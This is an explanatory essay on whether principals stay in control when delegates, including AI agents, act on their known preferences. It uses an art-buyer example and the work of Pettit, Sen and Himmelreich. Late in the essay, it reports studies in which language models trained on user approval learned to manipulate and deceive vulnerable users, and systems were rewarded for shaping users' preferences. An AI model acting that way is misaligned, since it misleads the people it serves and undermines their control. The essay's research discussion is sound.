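# Does a delegate who acts on a principal's known preferences remain under the principal's control?

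## What does it mean to act on someone's known preferences?

Delegation means letting someone else act on one's behalf and leaving some of the choices to them. Owners delegate to managers, clients to lawyers, and recently many people to software that answers their email. Delegates can wait for orders, but they often act without any, based on what they know the principal wants. Philosophy, law and economics all bear on whether the principal is still in control when this happens or merely content with the result, but the three fields use the word "control" differently.

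Take a small case. Ines owns a gallery, and Tom buys for her at auction. One evening he comes back with a drawing, and Ines is pleased to have it. He may have come to buy it in any of these ways:

- The order case: Ines told him to buy that drawing, and he did.
- The known-preference case: Ines said nothing about the drawing. Tom knows that she wants it and buys it for that reason.
- The same-taste case: Tom buys the drawing because he likes it. So does Ines.
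- The old-habit case: Tom buys the drawing because it is the sort of thing Ines wanted last year. She has not changed.
- The better-judgement case: Tom buys the drawing because he thinks it the best lot for her collection.
- The shaped-taste case: Tom's earlier purchases formed Ines's taste. She now wants drawings like this one, and he buys it because she does.

In all six cases, the same drawing hangs on the same wall, and Ines would say yes if asked only whether she had got what she wanted.

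Ines is the principal, and Tom is the delegate, who acts on her behalf with some discretion in how he does it. Lawyers and economists call him the agent, but philosophers use that word for anyone who acts, and engineers now use it for a kind of AI program, so "delegate" is clearer. The legal definition of this relationship includes control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents.

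Discretion is the range of choices that the principal leaves open. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a package sent overnight but does not say which courier to use, so the delegate picks one. If she had named FedEx, he would have had no choice of courier. She can also limit the choice without removing it, for instance by letting him spend up to $100 as long as the package arrives by 10 a.m.

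A known preference, finally, is something the principal wants, which the delegate knows she wants, and on which she has given no specific instruction. The last condition is a matter of degree, because instructions usually leave some details open. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses an instruction to turn a profit within a few months on an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which retail platform to use, which customers to approach or how to market to them. The delegate has to decide these things, and the American rules of agency, which the article quotes, require him to infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Even in the order case, Ines did not tell Tom how quickly to raise his bid or whether to bid by telephone. Most obedience therefore involves some acting on known preferences, and the order case differs from the known-preference case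 mainly in how much Ines has specified.

American law does not require an order either. According to the American Law Institute, a delegate has actual authority when he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to act as he does. If Tom formed that belief by reading Ines's diary, it would presumably not qualify, even if it was accurate. But authority mostly determines whether Ines has to pay for the drawing. A known preference also may not bind a delegate as firmly as an order would. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a question from the legal literature about whether a delegate may disregard a known preference if it makes no difference to the principal's economic interests and he thinks it misguided. That question could arise if Ines dislikes gilt frames and Tom is sure she is wrong about them. It seems less likely to arise if she has told him not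 to buy them.

### Match, influence, control and responsibility

People will make four different claims about the same purchase: that Ines got her way, that she had a hand in it, that she was in charge, and that it was her doing.

The first is about preference match, which means that the delegate does what the principal wants, whatever the reason. The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished this from power in a 1980 paper. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his distinction in order to criticise how rational choice theorists used it. Barry called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". If Ines would get the drawings she wants seven times in ten by keeping silent and nine times in ten by speaking up, her luck is 0.7 and her decisiveness is 0.2. A rival gallery owner with a luck of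 0.1 and a decisiveness of 0.8 also succeeds nine times in ten when she tries, so counting the drawings the two women get when they try would not reveal the difference between them. For Barry, a person's power grows with the amount of opposition against which they would still be decisive. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, which by itself makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

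"Luck" is a slightly misleading word here, since Barry's definition doesn't require chance. Keith Dowding, who developed the idea, called groups "systematically lucky" when they get what they want because of how society is structured, without having to act. His main example was capitalists. Lukes and Haglund object that a single match between someone's interests and the outcome may be luck, but chance cannot plausibly explain a match that recurs year after year. They point out that capitalists constrain politicians through their ordinary business, and that a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on what capitalists do.

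The objection seems right that a long run of matches between Tom's purchases and Ines's wishes needs an explanation, but that explanation need not involve Ines. If they had the same teacher at art school, the matches could continue for decades without her having anything to do with them.

To influence someone is to make some difference to what they do, and a person can have influence without benefiting from it. If an unguarded remark by Ines at a party puts Tom off a painting that she would have loved, she has influenced the purchase and lost the painting. *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) holds that the people control a state exactly to the extent that they have individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence over it, and that influence pushes the state in a direction they find acceptable. By this standard, the remark at the party would not count as control, because it pushed Tom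 the wrong way. Nor would a purchase that suited Ines but that she did nothing to bring about. Pettit was writing about citizens and governments, and his three conditions on influence may be more than the gallery case needs, but the two-part structure carries over well enough. Influence can also run in the other direction, as in the shaped-taste case, where Tom has had a good deal of influence over Ines.

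Responsibility concerns who has to answer for what happened, whether by explaining it, taking the blame or paying. Ines may owe the auction house money for a drawing that Tom chose badly, but that debt wouldn't show that she controlled his choice. *Difference-making and the control relation that grounds responsibility in hierarchical groups* (Himmelreich 2023) opens with a much graver case. Chris Gueffroy was the last person East German border guards shot dead at the Berlin Wall. Three years later, courts convicted soldiers and party leaders of manslaughter and murder. The leaders had not fired, so if they were responsible, something about their position has to explain why, and Himmelreich looks for a relation of control that could. That search makes sense only if control and responsibility are different things and one may explain the other. So the fact that Ines answers for Tom does not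 establish that she controls him.

### A definition on which match is enough

Control is the hard one of the four, and some researchers define it so that it is very close to "match". In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study a mathematical model in which several principals each hand over their decisions to a delegate, and the delegates then interact. They say there is a problem of control whenever a delegate fails to act in line with his principal's preferences. For example, there is one when a self-driving car takes the motorway but its passenger would rather have gone along the beach.

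They split control into alignment, which is how similar the two parties' preferences are, and capability, which is how well the delegate pursues his own. Alignment compares two lists of numbers, one for how much the principal values each outcome and one for how much the delegate does:

$$\mathrm{IA} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(\hat{u}_\nu - u_\nu)$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the principal's list and $u$ is the delegate's. The subscript $\nu$ means that a constant, such as the list's average, has been subtracted from each list and the result divided by its own size. This removes differences of scale between people with the same preferences. The function $m$ measures size. Alignment is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

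Suppose a sale has three lots, a drawing, a print and a bronze, which Ines values at 2, 1 and 0. If Tom values them at 20, 10 and 0, his alignment with her is 1, because only the scale differs. If he values them at 2, 0 and 1, he agrees about the drawing but prefers the bronze to the print, and his alignment is 0.5. This figure uses the plain average and ordinary Euclidean length, as Sourbut and colleagues do in their experiments. Capability is the share of the attainable value that the delegate secures, measured by his own preferences. If the best lot Tom could get is worth 2 to him and the worst 0, and he gets one worth 1, his capability is 0.5.

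In the same-taste case, Tom's numbers are the same as Ines's, so his alignment is 1, and if he bids well, his capability is 1 too. He scores exactly as he does in the known-preference case. The model doesn't represent why the two lists agree, or what Tom would do if hers changed and his did not. Ines also couldn't step in, because only delegates make moves in these games. Sourbut and colleagues leave games in which principals can also make moves as an extension for later work.

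This is not a mistake, because they want to know what determines how well principals fare, and the extent of an agreement matters more for that than its origin. They also show that control in this sense does not guarantee a good result. In some games, every delegate is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable, yet the only equilibrium leaves the principals, taken together, almost as far from their best outcome as the payoffs permit. For example, two buyers who each serve their own gallery faithfully can still badly harm their employers by bidding against each other.

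Philosophers usually require more than conformity to the principal's preferences. For example, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that, in the theory of meaningful human control, a system tracks a person's reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Lawyers also require more than conformity, but they have a different requirement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes commentary that ties the principal's right of control to a lasting capacity to assess the delegate, instruct him and end the relationship.

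If control is only conformity to the principal's preferences, then a principal whose delegate reliably does what she wants is in control by definition. Modellers can define the word that way, and one could call the dispute verbal, but the definition leaves no way to ask whether Ines controls Tom or is only satisfied with him.

### Why control cannot mean dictating every act

The opposite extreme, that Ines controls only what she orders, would make delegation pointless. Baum and colleagues describe the head of a research group who has an AI program handle her correspondence. It deals with dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and turning down minor requests. If she approves every one, she loses the time the program was meant to save. Good managers have long worked differently. On the model Baum and colleagues take from the management writer Peter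 Drucker, a manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, assesses the results afterwards, and does not intervene in between.

The delegate also often knows something that the principal does not. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a paper in economic theory, starts from the resulting trade-off. Delegation uses the delegate's private information, but it also lets him steer the decision towards his own interests. If the principal narrows his discretion, she limits the steering but makes the decision less responsive to the circumstances. In the paper's model, her loss is the mismatch between the ideal action in the circumstances and the one the delegate takes. She has no reliable idea of which circumstances to expect, so she picks the rule whose worst loss is smallest. Tom, standing in the saleroom on Thursday, can see that the drawing has a repaired tear and that the one serious rival has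 gone home. If Ines fixed the lot and the price on Monday, he cannot act on either fact.

The same reasoning has been applied to military AI, where the stakes are far higher. An opinion piece in the defence outlet Breaking Defense (2026) argues that requiring human approval of every intermediate step would sacrifice the speed and scope that make military AI attractive. It proposes instead to build human preferences, such as a commander's intent for an operation, into the software. As in Ines's case, the question is whether building in the commander's intent gives the commander control over what the software does.

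So if Ines has control in the known-preference case, she has it without having chosen the drawing, and it must be more than her liking the drawing. Whether a delegate who acts on his principal's known preferences remains under her control involves two further questions. The first is what makes the delegate's conduct depend on the principal. It may be enough that the outcome follows what she would choose, even though she makes no choice, which philosophers call indirect control. Or it may also matter what the delegate's reasons are and whether he would act differently if the reasons were different. The second question is what each of them has to know. In the old-habit case, Tom is right about Ines, but his information is a year old. Ines may not know which of the six cases she is in, since their descriptions don't specify this.

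## Is getting what you would have chosen the same as being in control?

Ines made no choice about the drawing in the known-preference case, but she would have chosen it if Tom had asked her. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that getting what you would have chosen could be enough for liberty. He came to the question through his 1970 theorem, the "liberal paradox", which concerns rules for turning individual preferences into a decision for a society. As Pettit (2001) summarises it in *Capability and Freedom*, no such rule can produce a complete and consistent ranking if it also accepts whatever preferences people have, chooses x over y whenever everybody prefers x, and makes at least two people "decisive" over matters in their personal sphere.

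Critics asked what "decisive" meant. A person might be decisive because she picks between A and B herself, or because the result is whatever she would have picked, even if someone else picks it. The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen defended the second, wider one and called what it describes "indirect liberty."

Sen's main example is an unconscious patient. Fröhlich (2013), in *Reflexões sobre a liberdade*, reports the version in Sen's "Well-being, Agency and Freedom" (1985). Doctors offer two treatments to the person responsible for the patient. One is more likely to work and is expected to bring a faster recovery, but its inventors tested it on live animals, which the patient rejects on ethical grounds. The responsible person picks the other. The patient has chosen nothing and may recover more slowly, but Sen thought this served the patient's liberty. He wrote in "Liberty and Social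 Choice" (1983), in a passage Pettit quotes, that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

In this example, what the patient prefers differs from what is good for him. Doctors who ignored his convictions and gave him the faster treatment would be looking after him well, much as Tom does in the better-judgement case. The responsible person instead does what the patient would have done, even though it is probably worse for his health.

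Sen examined the idea that liberty is a kind of control in *Liberty as Control* (1982), and in the 1985 essay he distinguished control from power. Effective power is the ability to get the results one would choose, however they come about. Procedural control is directing the process oneself, whether or not one succeeds. A collector who does all her own bidding and loses every lot has procedural control but very little power. Someone who can walk home safely because the police keep the streets safe has power over her safety, but she lacks procedural control because she doesn't direct the police. Fröhlich adds that it is hard to imagine a society in which people directly controlled everything that affects them.

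In Sen's vocabulary, the patient has power but lacks control. Pettit uses "control" more broadly and says that the patient has indirect control, so the disagreement is only partly about the word. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, argued that Sen's 1983 defence fails and that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. Other critics, including Robert Nozick, had already made the second objection.

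The case for Pettit's broader usage is stronger than it may look. Suppose that, without an order, Tom would have bought whatever Ines would have told him to buy, whether that was the drawing, the bronze, or nothing. Then an order would never have changed what he bought. Orders mainly serve to tell Tom what she wants, and he already knows. It would also be odd if Ines lost control of her gallery by employing people who understand her so well that she rarely has to give orders.

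G. A. Cohen accused Sen of holding an "athletic" ideal, in which people live well only if they actively choose most of what happens to them. Pettit replies that Sen values having people's preferences determine what happens to them, and that this leaves plenty of room for letting others do the work.

### What must depend on what

Pettit is careful to say that getting what one prefers, even routinely, is not enough. Ines must get the drawing because she prefers it. Let $p$ be her preference between two lots, A and B, and let $o$ be the lot that she ends up with. A preference match is the single fact that $o = p$. For her preference to be decisive, two things have to be true at once:

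$$\text{if } p = A \text{ then } o = A, \qquad \text{if } p = B \text{ then } o = B$$

Pettit uses "content-independence" to mean that the principal gets her way whatever she prefers. Her control is direct if a choice she makes ensures that the outcome depends on her preference, and indirect if it does so without her making a choice.

Without the requirement, he argues, people could free themselves by changing what they want. A prisoner who will stay inside regardless gets what he wants once he learns to want to stay, but that does not make him free. Economists have often overlooked this point. Sen (1987) notes in *Freedom of Choice* that, in standard theory, a shopper who loses every option except the one she was going to choose is as well off as before, because the theory compares only what she ends up with. Sen questions whether it is reasonable to give no value to the options themselves.

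The preference in these conditionals is a disposition that Ines has now, and it can include exceptions. If she wants the drawing but would stand aside for the artist's widow, Tom follows her preference when he lets the widow have it. Pettit also assumes that a hypothetical choice must express something about the actual person, since otherwise respecting it would give her no power. That seems to block one defence of the better-judgement case, that Tom followed Ines's preference because she would have wanted the bronze if she had had his taste. That choice would reflect a taste she doesn't have. Tom can still say that she would have refused the drawing if she had known about the repaired tear, because the actual Ines dislikes damaged paper.

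A principal's preferences can determine what her delegate does under quite different arrangements. Pettit lists several. The delegate may follow what she says now or what she told him in the past. He may guess what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss him if he guesses badly. Or he may try to please someone who resembles her, while she allows this only because it gets her what she wants. He need not know that she is allowing it.

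Pettit calls her control in the last arrangement virtual. Her preference does nothing from day to day, but if the results stopped suiting her, she would review the arrangement and change it. His *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) treats the difference between active and virtual control as independent of the difference between direct and indirect control. For the gallery, the four combinations might look like this:

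| | Active | Virtual |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Ines bids for herself and thinks about each bid. | Ines bids for herself out of habit, but would stop and think if the habit began to lose her the lots she wants. |
| **Indirect** | Tom finds out what Ines wants and buys it for that reason. | Tom buys by some other rule. Ines keeps him on only because the results suit her, and would change the arrangement if they didn't. |

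The two kinds of indirect control differ in who keeps the purchases in line with what Ines wants. Under active control Tom does this, while under virtual control Ines has to do it herself, by noticing that something has gone wrong and acting on it. If she spent a year in hospital without seeing the collection, active control could continue, but virtual control would lapse, even if every purchase that year happened to please her.

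### Agreement without dependence

In the same-taste case, Tom buys the drawing because he likes it. If Ines came to prefer bronzes, he would still buy the drawing, so the second conditional is false.

Cohen suspected that many of Sen's examples were of this kind, and that Sen was crediting people with liberty when their preferences just happened to be satisfied. Pettit doesn't defend Sen against the general charge, but he does defend the example of the police. People generally want not to be mugged, and the police act because people want this. If the police stopped serving one citizen's preference, Pettit assumes, they would have stopped serving everybody's, and the public would force them to change.

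This works only because the citizen is typical. Suppose one woman would rather have fewer patrols in her street, and accepts that this means more muggings. The police will ignore her, because they respond to the preference that citizens share, and she benefited from that only as long as she happened to agree. Pettit concedes that the control citizens have in this way is modest and collective, which may leave an individual principal with very little. If Tom bought for twenty collectors and followed their common taste, Ines could not say that her own preference decided what he bought.

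The same-taste case looks different if Ines hired Tom because he shares her taste. In his later work on political representation, Pettit distinguishes between responsive and indicative representatives. A responsive representative adjusts what he does to what the people he represents want. An indicative representative resembles them closely enough for his own view to be good evidence of theirs. A citizens' assembly whose members mirror the population is indicative, so its members can simply say what they think. If Ines picked Tom as an indicative delegate and would replace him if their tastes diverged, their agreement is no accident, and she has virtual control.

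However, this is control over who does the buying and over the overall pattern of purchases, not over each lot. If Ines stops liking drawings on Monday, Tom will still buy one on Thursday, and he will continue until she notices and finds someone else. Whether that delay matters depends on what is at stake. Ines can sell an unwanted drawing, but a patient whose responsible person simply shares his general outlook may get only one treatment.

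### Dependence in the wrong direction

A record of matches also can't show who is adapting to whom. The political scientist Robert Dahl encountered this problem in *The Concept of Power* (1957), when he tried to rank United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions matched their positions. A senator with no views of his own who always guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank first. Common sense suggests that the Senate influences this chameleon, rather than the reverse.

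Suppose Ines has no settled idea of what she wants and comes to like whatever Tom buys. His purchases would match her preferences perfectly, but Tom would be running the gallery. If Tom instead adapts his purchases to her preferences, he is doing his job as her delegate.

Adaptation by the delegate can be hard to see, because the principal may do nothing. Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, described it in the 1930s as the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their conduct to how someone else would react, so that person influences them without acting. Tom leaves a gilt frame in the saleroom because he expects Ines to dislike it. An observer who recorded only their actions would conclude that she had no part in his decision. Pettit relies on the same mechanism to argue that citizens have some control over a government that is afraid of annoying them.

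Jack Nagel's *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) defines power as a causal relation between a person's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. This definition covers both cases. Ines has power over the frame because preferences can cause things without any visible act. The chameleon has no power over the Senate, because the causation runs from the Senate to the chameleon's preferences.

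The shaped-taste case is harder because its last step satisfies Nagel's definition. Tom buys the drawing because Ines wants drawings like it, but he caused her to want them. In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash cites an example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora tells her husband that he arranged everything to suit his own tastes, "and so I came to have the same tastes as yours". She then adds that perhaps she only pretended to.

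Whether Ines is in control depends on whether we consider her present preferences or the ones she had before she met Tom. If she wants bronzes tomorrow, Tom will buy bronzes, so her present preference decides what he buys. But if she had preferred bronzes before she met him, he might well have persuaded her to prefer drawings, and the same drawing would now be on the wall. If so, her original taste made no difference, and she controls each purchase but has not controlled the direction of the collection.

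Content-independence alone doesn't settle whether a principal is in control when her delegate has shaped her preferences, because one can apply it to her current preference and ignore where that preference came from. Pettit's argument about the prisoner suggests that she isn't, though he doesn't draw that conclusion in the 2001 paper. If the prisoner can't become free by learning to like his cell, it would be strange if his jailer could make him free by teaching him to like it. Otherwise, a delegate could put his principal in perfect control by training her to want whatever he already planned to do.

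Influencing a principal's taste doesn't always destroy her control, since everyone's taste is influenced by something. If Ines hired Tom partly to educate her taste, her earlier preferences explain that education as well as the purchases, and she would have ended it if she had disliked how her taste was changing. Influence seems to undermine control when the principal's earlier preferences had no effect on whether or how it happened. This test is rough, because people often can't say afterwards what they would have objected to before.

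A delegate who only wants to please might shape the principal's tastes without any wish to dominate. Suppose Tom buys Ines one lot at each of four sales and measures his success by how pleased she is with each lot when it arrives. She values a drawing at 6 and a print at 4, but after living with two prints she would value prints at 10. Four drawings would score 24, while four prints would score 4 + 4 + 10 + 10 = 28, so he buys prints. Tom has overridden her preferences if we judge by her tastes at the start, when four prints were worth 16 to her and four drawings 24, but he has served them if we judge by her tastes at the end, when the prints are worth 40.

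In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues formally model an AI system whose user's preferences can change, partly because of what the system does. They show that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward the system for influencing them in ways the user may not want. They also compare eight ways of defining what such a system should aim at, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. So there is no agreed formula for deciding whether a delegate should follow the principal's earlier or later preferences.

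A delegate usually has to rely on signs that the principal is satisfied. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to win it through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved acceptably with the rest. The experiment measured simulated users' feedback, so it doesn't establish that real people's preferences would change, but it shows that training a delegate on approval can teach it to get approval without serving the person. Nora's remark about pretending describes a similar gap, except that there the principal deceives the delegate.

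A technology can influence people without optimising anything. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral thesis on the control of AI, Kuilman (2025) observes that even owning a hammer leads people to look for things to hit. Once people are used to a technology, they may stop seeing it as open to debate, as has happened with cars. Kuilman argues that such influence makes it harder for a system to track the relevant human reasons and for anyone to trace its behaviour to a responsible person.

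### Service that depends on goodwill

Suppose now that Tom buys what Ines wants because he is fond of her, and would buy something else if she wanted that instead. He has money of his own and takes no salary. He could stop at any time, and she would have no way to make him start again.

Pettit thinks this is not enough. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live at another's mercy, even if that person is kind. He therefore requires that a preference be decisive independently of both its content and its context, including other people's goodwill. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his income on his poor subjects. They get food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and flights to the best foreign hospitals. They may decline any of it, so they get what they want whichever way their preferences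 go. But they have this power only as long as he feels like giving it.

The argument has the same form as the one about the prisoner. If dependence on favour did not matter, people whose masters disliked them could become free by learning to flatter. In a variation on the example, the subjects can secure their benefits by fawning on the ruler's family and favourites. Pettit expects readers to find this repellent, and to see that the subjects lose something even if the hospital flights continue. Ines might notice a smaller loss of the same kind if she found herself flattering Tom about his ties.

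In another of Pettit's examples, as Qizilbash recounts it, Nora's husband lets her do nearly anything within the conventions of the time. He forbids macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Pettit says that she has free rein but her husband is still in control, which republican theory calls domination.

Sen rejected this as an account of all freedom. Qizilbash sets out his reply, which compares three situations of a disabled woman:

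- No one helps her, and she can't leave her house.
- Volunteers with goodwill always help her, and she goes out whenever she likes.
- She has well-paid servants who must obey her, and she goes out whenever she likes.

On the republican view, the woman is free to move about only when she has the servants. Sen replies that this puts her in the same class when volunteers help her go wherever she likes as when nobody helps her and she is stuck indoors. Freedom has several aspects, and he thinks republicans see only one of them. Qizilbash suggests that Sen's approach can also account for what is wrong with depending on volunteers. If this dependence damages her self-respect, she lacks the ability to live with self-respect, and Sen's approach can treat that ability as important.

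Sen seems to be right that her preference explains what happens. The volunteers take her out because she wants to go, and they leave her at home when she would rather stay in. Pettit would object that her preference isn't decisive, because it isn't sufficient without the volunteers' favour. But no preference is sufficient by itself. The servants' obedience depends on her money and on whatever obliges them to obey, either of which could fail.

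Pettit accepts that people can be more or less independent of others' favour, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will on them, and that deciding how much independence is enough takes judgement. Brian Barry's view of power also implies that a principal whose delegate serves her only out of affection has little power, because she could overcome very little opposition.

So the republican objection shows that Ines's control is fragile, not that she has none. Suppose that Tom, whether he acts out of fondness or for a salary, buys the drawing because she wants it and would have bought something else if she had wanted that. Her preference then determines what he buys on the night of the sale in either case. The cases differ in whether she can count on that control next year, and in what she may feel she has to do to keep it. Whether she must also have the right to give Tom new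 instructions is a separate question.

### What the principal's preference has to explain

Getting what one would have chosen can be part of being in control, but it isn't enough. The principal's preference must also explain what the delegate does. In the better-judgement case, Ines's preference doesn't explain Tom's purchase, because he would have bought the best lot for the collection whatever she thought of it.

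The old-habit case is closer, because one of Ines's preferences does explain the purchase. But that preference is from last year, and Tom would have bought the same drawing even if she had changed her mind in the spring. Pettit allows a delegate to take guidance from past instructions, which seems reasonable while the principal can be expected to revise them when she changes her mind. Ines can't be expected to correct Tom's habit in the same way, because she may not know he has it.

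Ines controls the purchase through Tom only if he gets the drawing for her because she wants it. It is not enough for her preference to explain the purchase. A rival dealer might buy the drawing to keep it from her, and would have left it alone if she hadn't wanted it. Her preference would completely explain his purchase, but she would have no control over him worth having.

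## How can a superior control what a subordinate decides?

An army commander may never meet the soldiers who carry out her orders, and often doesn't mind which of them does it. If she controls what happens, it must be possible to control an outcome while leaving much of it to somebody else. Himmelreich tries to explain how. His account covers only the part of responsibility that depends on control, not other conditions such as what the person knew.

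### A killing with too many possible killers

Anne, a commander, orders her soldiers to shoot Collin, an innocent man. Each soldier goes to a different post. Collin passes Bert's post first, and Bert shoots him, knowing that Ben or Bob would have done it if he had refused. Anne and Bert both seem responsible for what they did.

One might explain this by saying that both caused the death, but Himmelreich points out that the two main families of theories of causation make this difficult. On production theories, a cause passes some force or physical quantity on to its effect, as when one billiard ball hits another. Bert's shot does this, but Anne's order may not. On the simplest dependence theory, an effect would not have happened without its causes. Collin would have lived if Anne had given no order, so she is a cause of his death. But he would have died without Bert, so Bert is not a cause.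 If a second commander, Ashley, would have given the order in Anne's place, Collin would also have died without Anne, so she would not be a cause either.

Organisations create this redundancy on purpose by putting several subordinates under each superior, so that the work still gets done if one of them fails. Himmelreich thinks hierarchies have such backups at almost every level, so a theory that can't account for them will fail for most of the people in an army or a large company.

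### The two conditionals

Himmelreich's solution starts from a definition. Let $a$ be a person, $i$ an intention of hers, and $x$ an outcome that actually occurs. Then $a$ makes a difference to $x$ if and only if two conditionals are true:

$$\text{if } a \text{ did not have } i, \text{ then } x \text{ would not occur}$$

$$\text{if } a \text{ had } i, \text{ then } x \text{ would occur}$$

He calls the first the negative conditional and the second the positive conditional. Anne's intention takes the form of an order, so the negative conditional means that she could have prevented the killing by not giving the order, and the positive conditional means that she could ensure the killing by giving it.

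The positive conditional may seem to add nothing to the facts that Anne gave the order and Collin died, and on the standard theory of such conditionals, from the philosopher David Lewis, it would add nothing. To test "if P, then Q", Lewis takes the possible situations in which P is true, picks those most like the actual one, and checks whether Q is true in them. He also assumes that no other situation is as much like the actual one as the actual one is like itself. So if P is actually true, the actual situation is the only one to check, and if Q is true there too, the conditional is true.

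Himmelreich therefore follows List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, which counts several slightly different situations as equally close. List and Menzies argue that Lewis thought some differences should not count, so a situation that differs only in those respects should be as close as the actual one. The positive conditional then requires Collin to die in every nearby situation in which Anne gives the order, including those where he sets out ten minutes later or takes another street.

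List and Menzies were addressing a different problem, whether an intention can cause an action if some pattern of firing neurons is already sufficient for it. They wanted a test that picks out causes at the right level of detail. Suppose a drug cures a disease at any dose of 150 mg or more, but not at smaller doses, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "More than 50 mg" is too loose because a patient who took 100 mg would still be ill, so the positive conditional is false. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific because 200 mg would also have worked, so the negative conditional is false.

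Without the positive conditional, Himmelreich's account would count people as being in control of too much. Suppose Edward, the only knife sharpener in town, sharpens Giulia's knives, foreseeing that she might cut herself, and she does. She would not have cut herself if he had left the knives blunt, so the negative conditional is true. But in many nearby situations he sharpens them and she comes to no harm, so the positive conditional is false. Himmelreich concludes that Edward isn't the agent of her injury, despite his foresight.

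Lewis had a similar example. He writes a strong reference for a student, who gets the job. The other candidates then take up different careers, meet different partners and have different children. None of this would have happened without the letter, but it would be absurd to say that Lewis controlled who was born. He suggested that the relation between a person and what she does must not be sensitive to circumstances, and the positive conditional is one way to state this requirement. Lewis had stated both conditionals in 1973, as a definition of causal dependence, before he set the positive one aside.

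The negative conditional excludes people who could not have prevented the outcome. Like Pettit's conditionals, it excludes Ines in the same-taste case. Himmelreich also requires that the connection still hold when other things change slightly.

### Which outcomes does the superior control?

The negative conditional also excludes Bert, since Collin would have died whatever Bert did. Himmelreich answers that Bert makes a difference to a different outcome. He borrows the idea from Peter van Inwagen, who treated someone murdering Caesar, someone stabbing him and someone poisoning him as three different outcomes. Stabbing and poisoning are two ways for the murder to happen.

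Himmelreich represents an outcome as the set of possible situations in which it occurs. One outcome is nested in another if its set is only part of the other's set. For example, the outcome that Bert shoots Collin is nested in the outcome that someone shoots Collin. Bert makes a difference to whether he is the one who shoots Collin, because if he refuses, someone else will do it. Anne makes a difference to whether anyone shoots Collin. She could have prevented Bert from shooting Collin by giving no order, but she couldn't ensure that Bert would be the one to shoot.

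We can describe the gallery in the same way. Suppose Ines orders the drawing. Tom normally goes to the sale, but if he can't or won't, a substitute, Rosa, goes. Whoever goes will bid until they win the drawing, which costs less than $2,000 unless a rival turns up. Without an order, neither of them bids. This gives eight situations, which we can treat as equally close to the actual one.

| | Ines orders the drawing | Buyer at the sale | Rival bids | Gallery gets the drawing | Tom buys it | Gallery gets it for under $2,000 |
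|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | Tom | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | Tom | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | Rosa | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | Rosa | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | Tom | no | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | Tom | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | Rosa | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | Rosa | yes | no | no | no |

The gallery gets the drawing in all four situations in which Ines orders it and in none of the others, so both conditionals are true and she controls whether the gallery gets it. Tom buys the drawing in only two of those four situations, so the positive conditional is false for his buying it. It is also false for the low price. Ines can prevent either outcome by staying silent, but she can't ensure either one.

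To see what Tom controls, we have to hold the order fixed and look only at the first four rows. He controls whether he buys the drawing himself, but not whether the gallery gets it, because Rosa would buy it if he stayed at home. Nobody at the gallery controls whether the price stays below $2,000.

If Tom went to the sale in every nearby situation where Ines gave the order, she would also control the finer outcome. Himmelreich calls this proxy action, in which a subordinate acts in his superior's place almost as if he were her tool.

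The account is less convincing when the superior is herself redundant. Ashley would have ordered the killing if Anne hadn't, so Anne does not make a difference to whether Collin dies. Himmelreich says that she makes a difference to whether Collin dies on her order. But nobody can die on an order that Anne never gave, so the negative conditional is true because of how we have described the outcome. He grants that such descriptions may look contrived, but replies that they capture the familiar idea that people in hierarchies can choose what part they play, though what the hierarchy does may not be up to them.

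This reply seems good if the question is what Anne is responsible for, since it matters morally that the order was hers. It helps less if the question is how much she controls. If Ines's business partner would have ordered the drawing anyway, Ines controls whether the gallery gets it on her order, but not whether the gallery gets it at all.

### Preventing and fine-tuning

Himmelreich uses nested outcomes to explain why superiors often seem more responsible than the people who carry out the act. The Jerusalem court that sentenced Adolf Eichmann to death in 1961 held that responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who uses the weapon. The commanders convicted over the Berlin Wall shootings also received longer sentences than the soldiers. Christopher Kutz had attributed such differences to what superiors and subordinates intend, but Himmelreich attributes them at least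 partly to what they control.

He counts a person who makes a difference to the coarse outcome as having full control over it, and someone who makes a difference only to an outcome nested inside it as having less. Other things being equal, less control means less responsibility. The comparison works only along a chain of command, and it doesn't yield a number for comparing Anne's control with that of a commander in another army.

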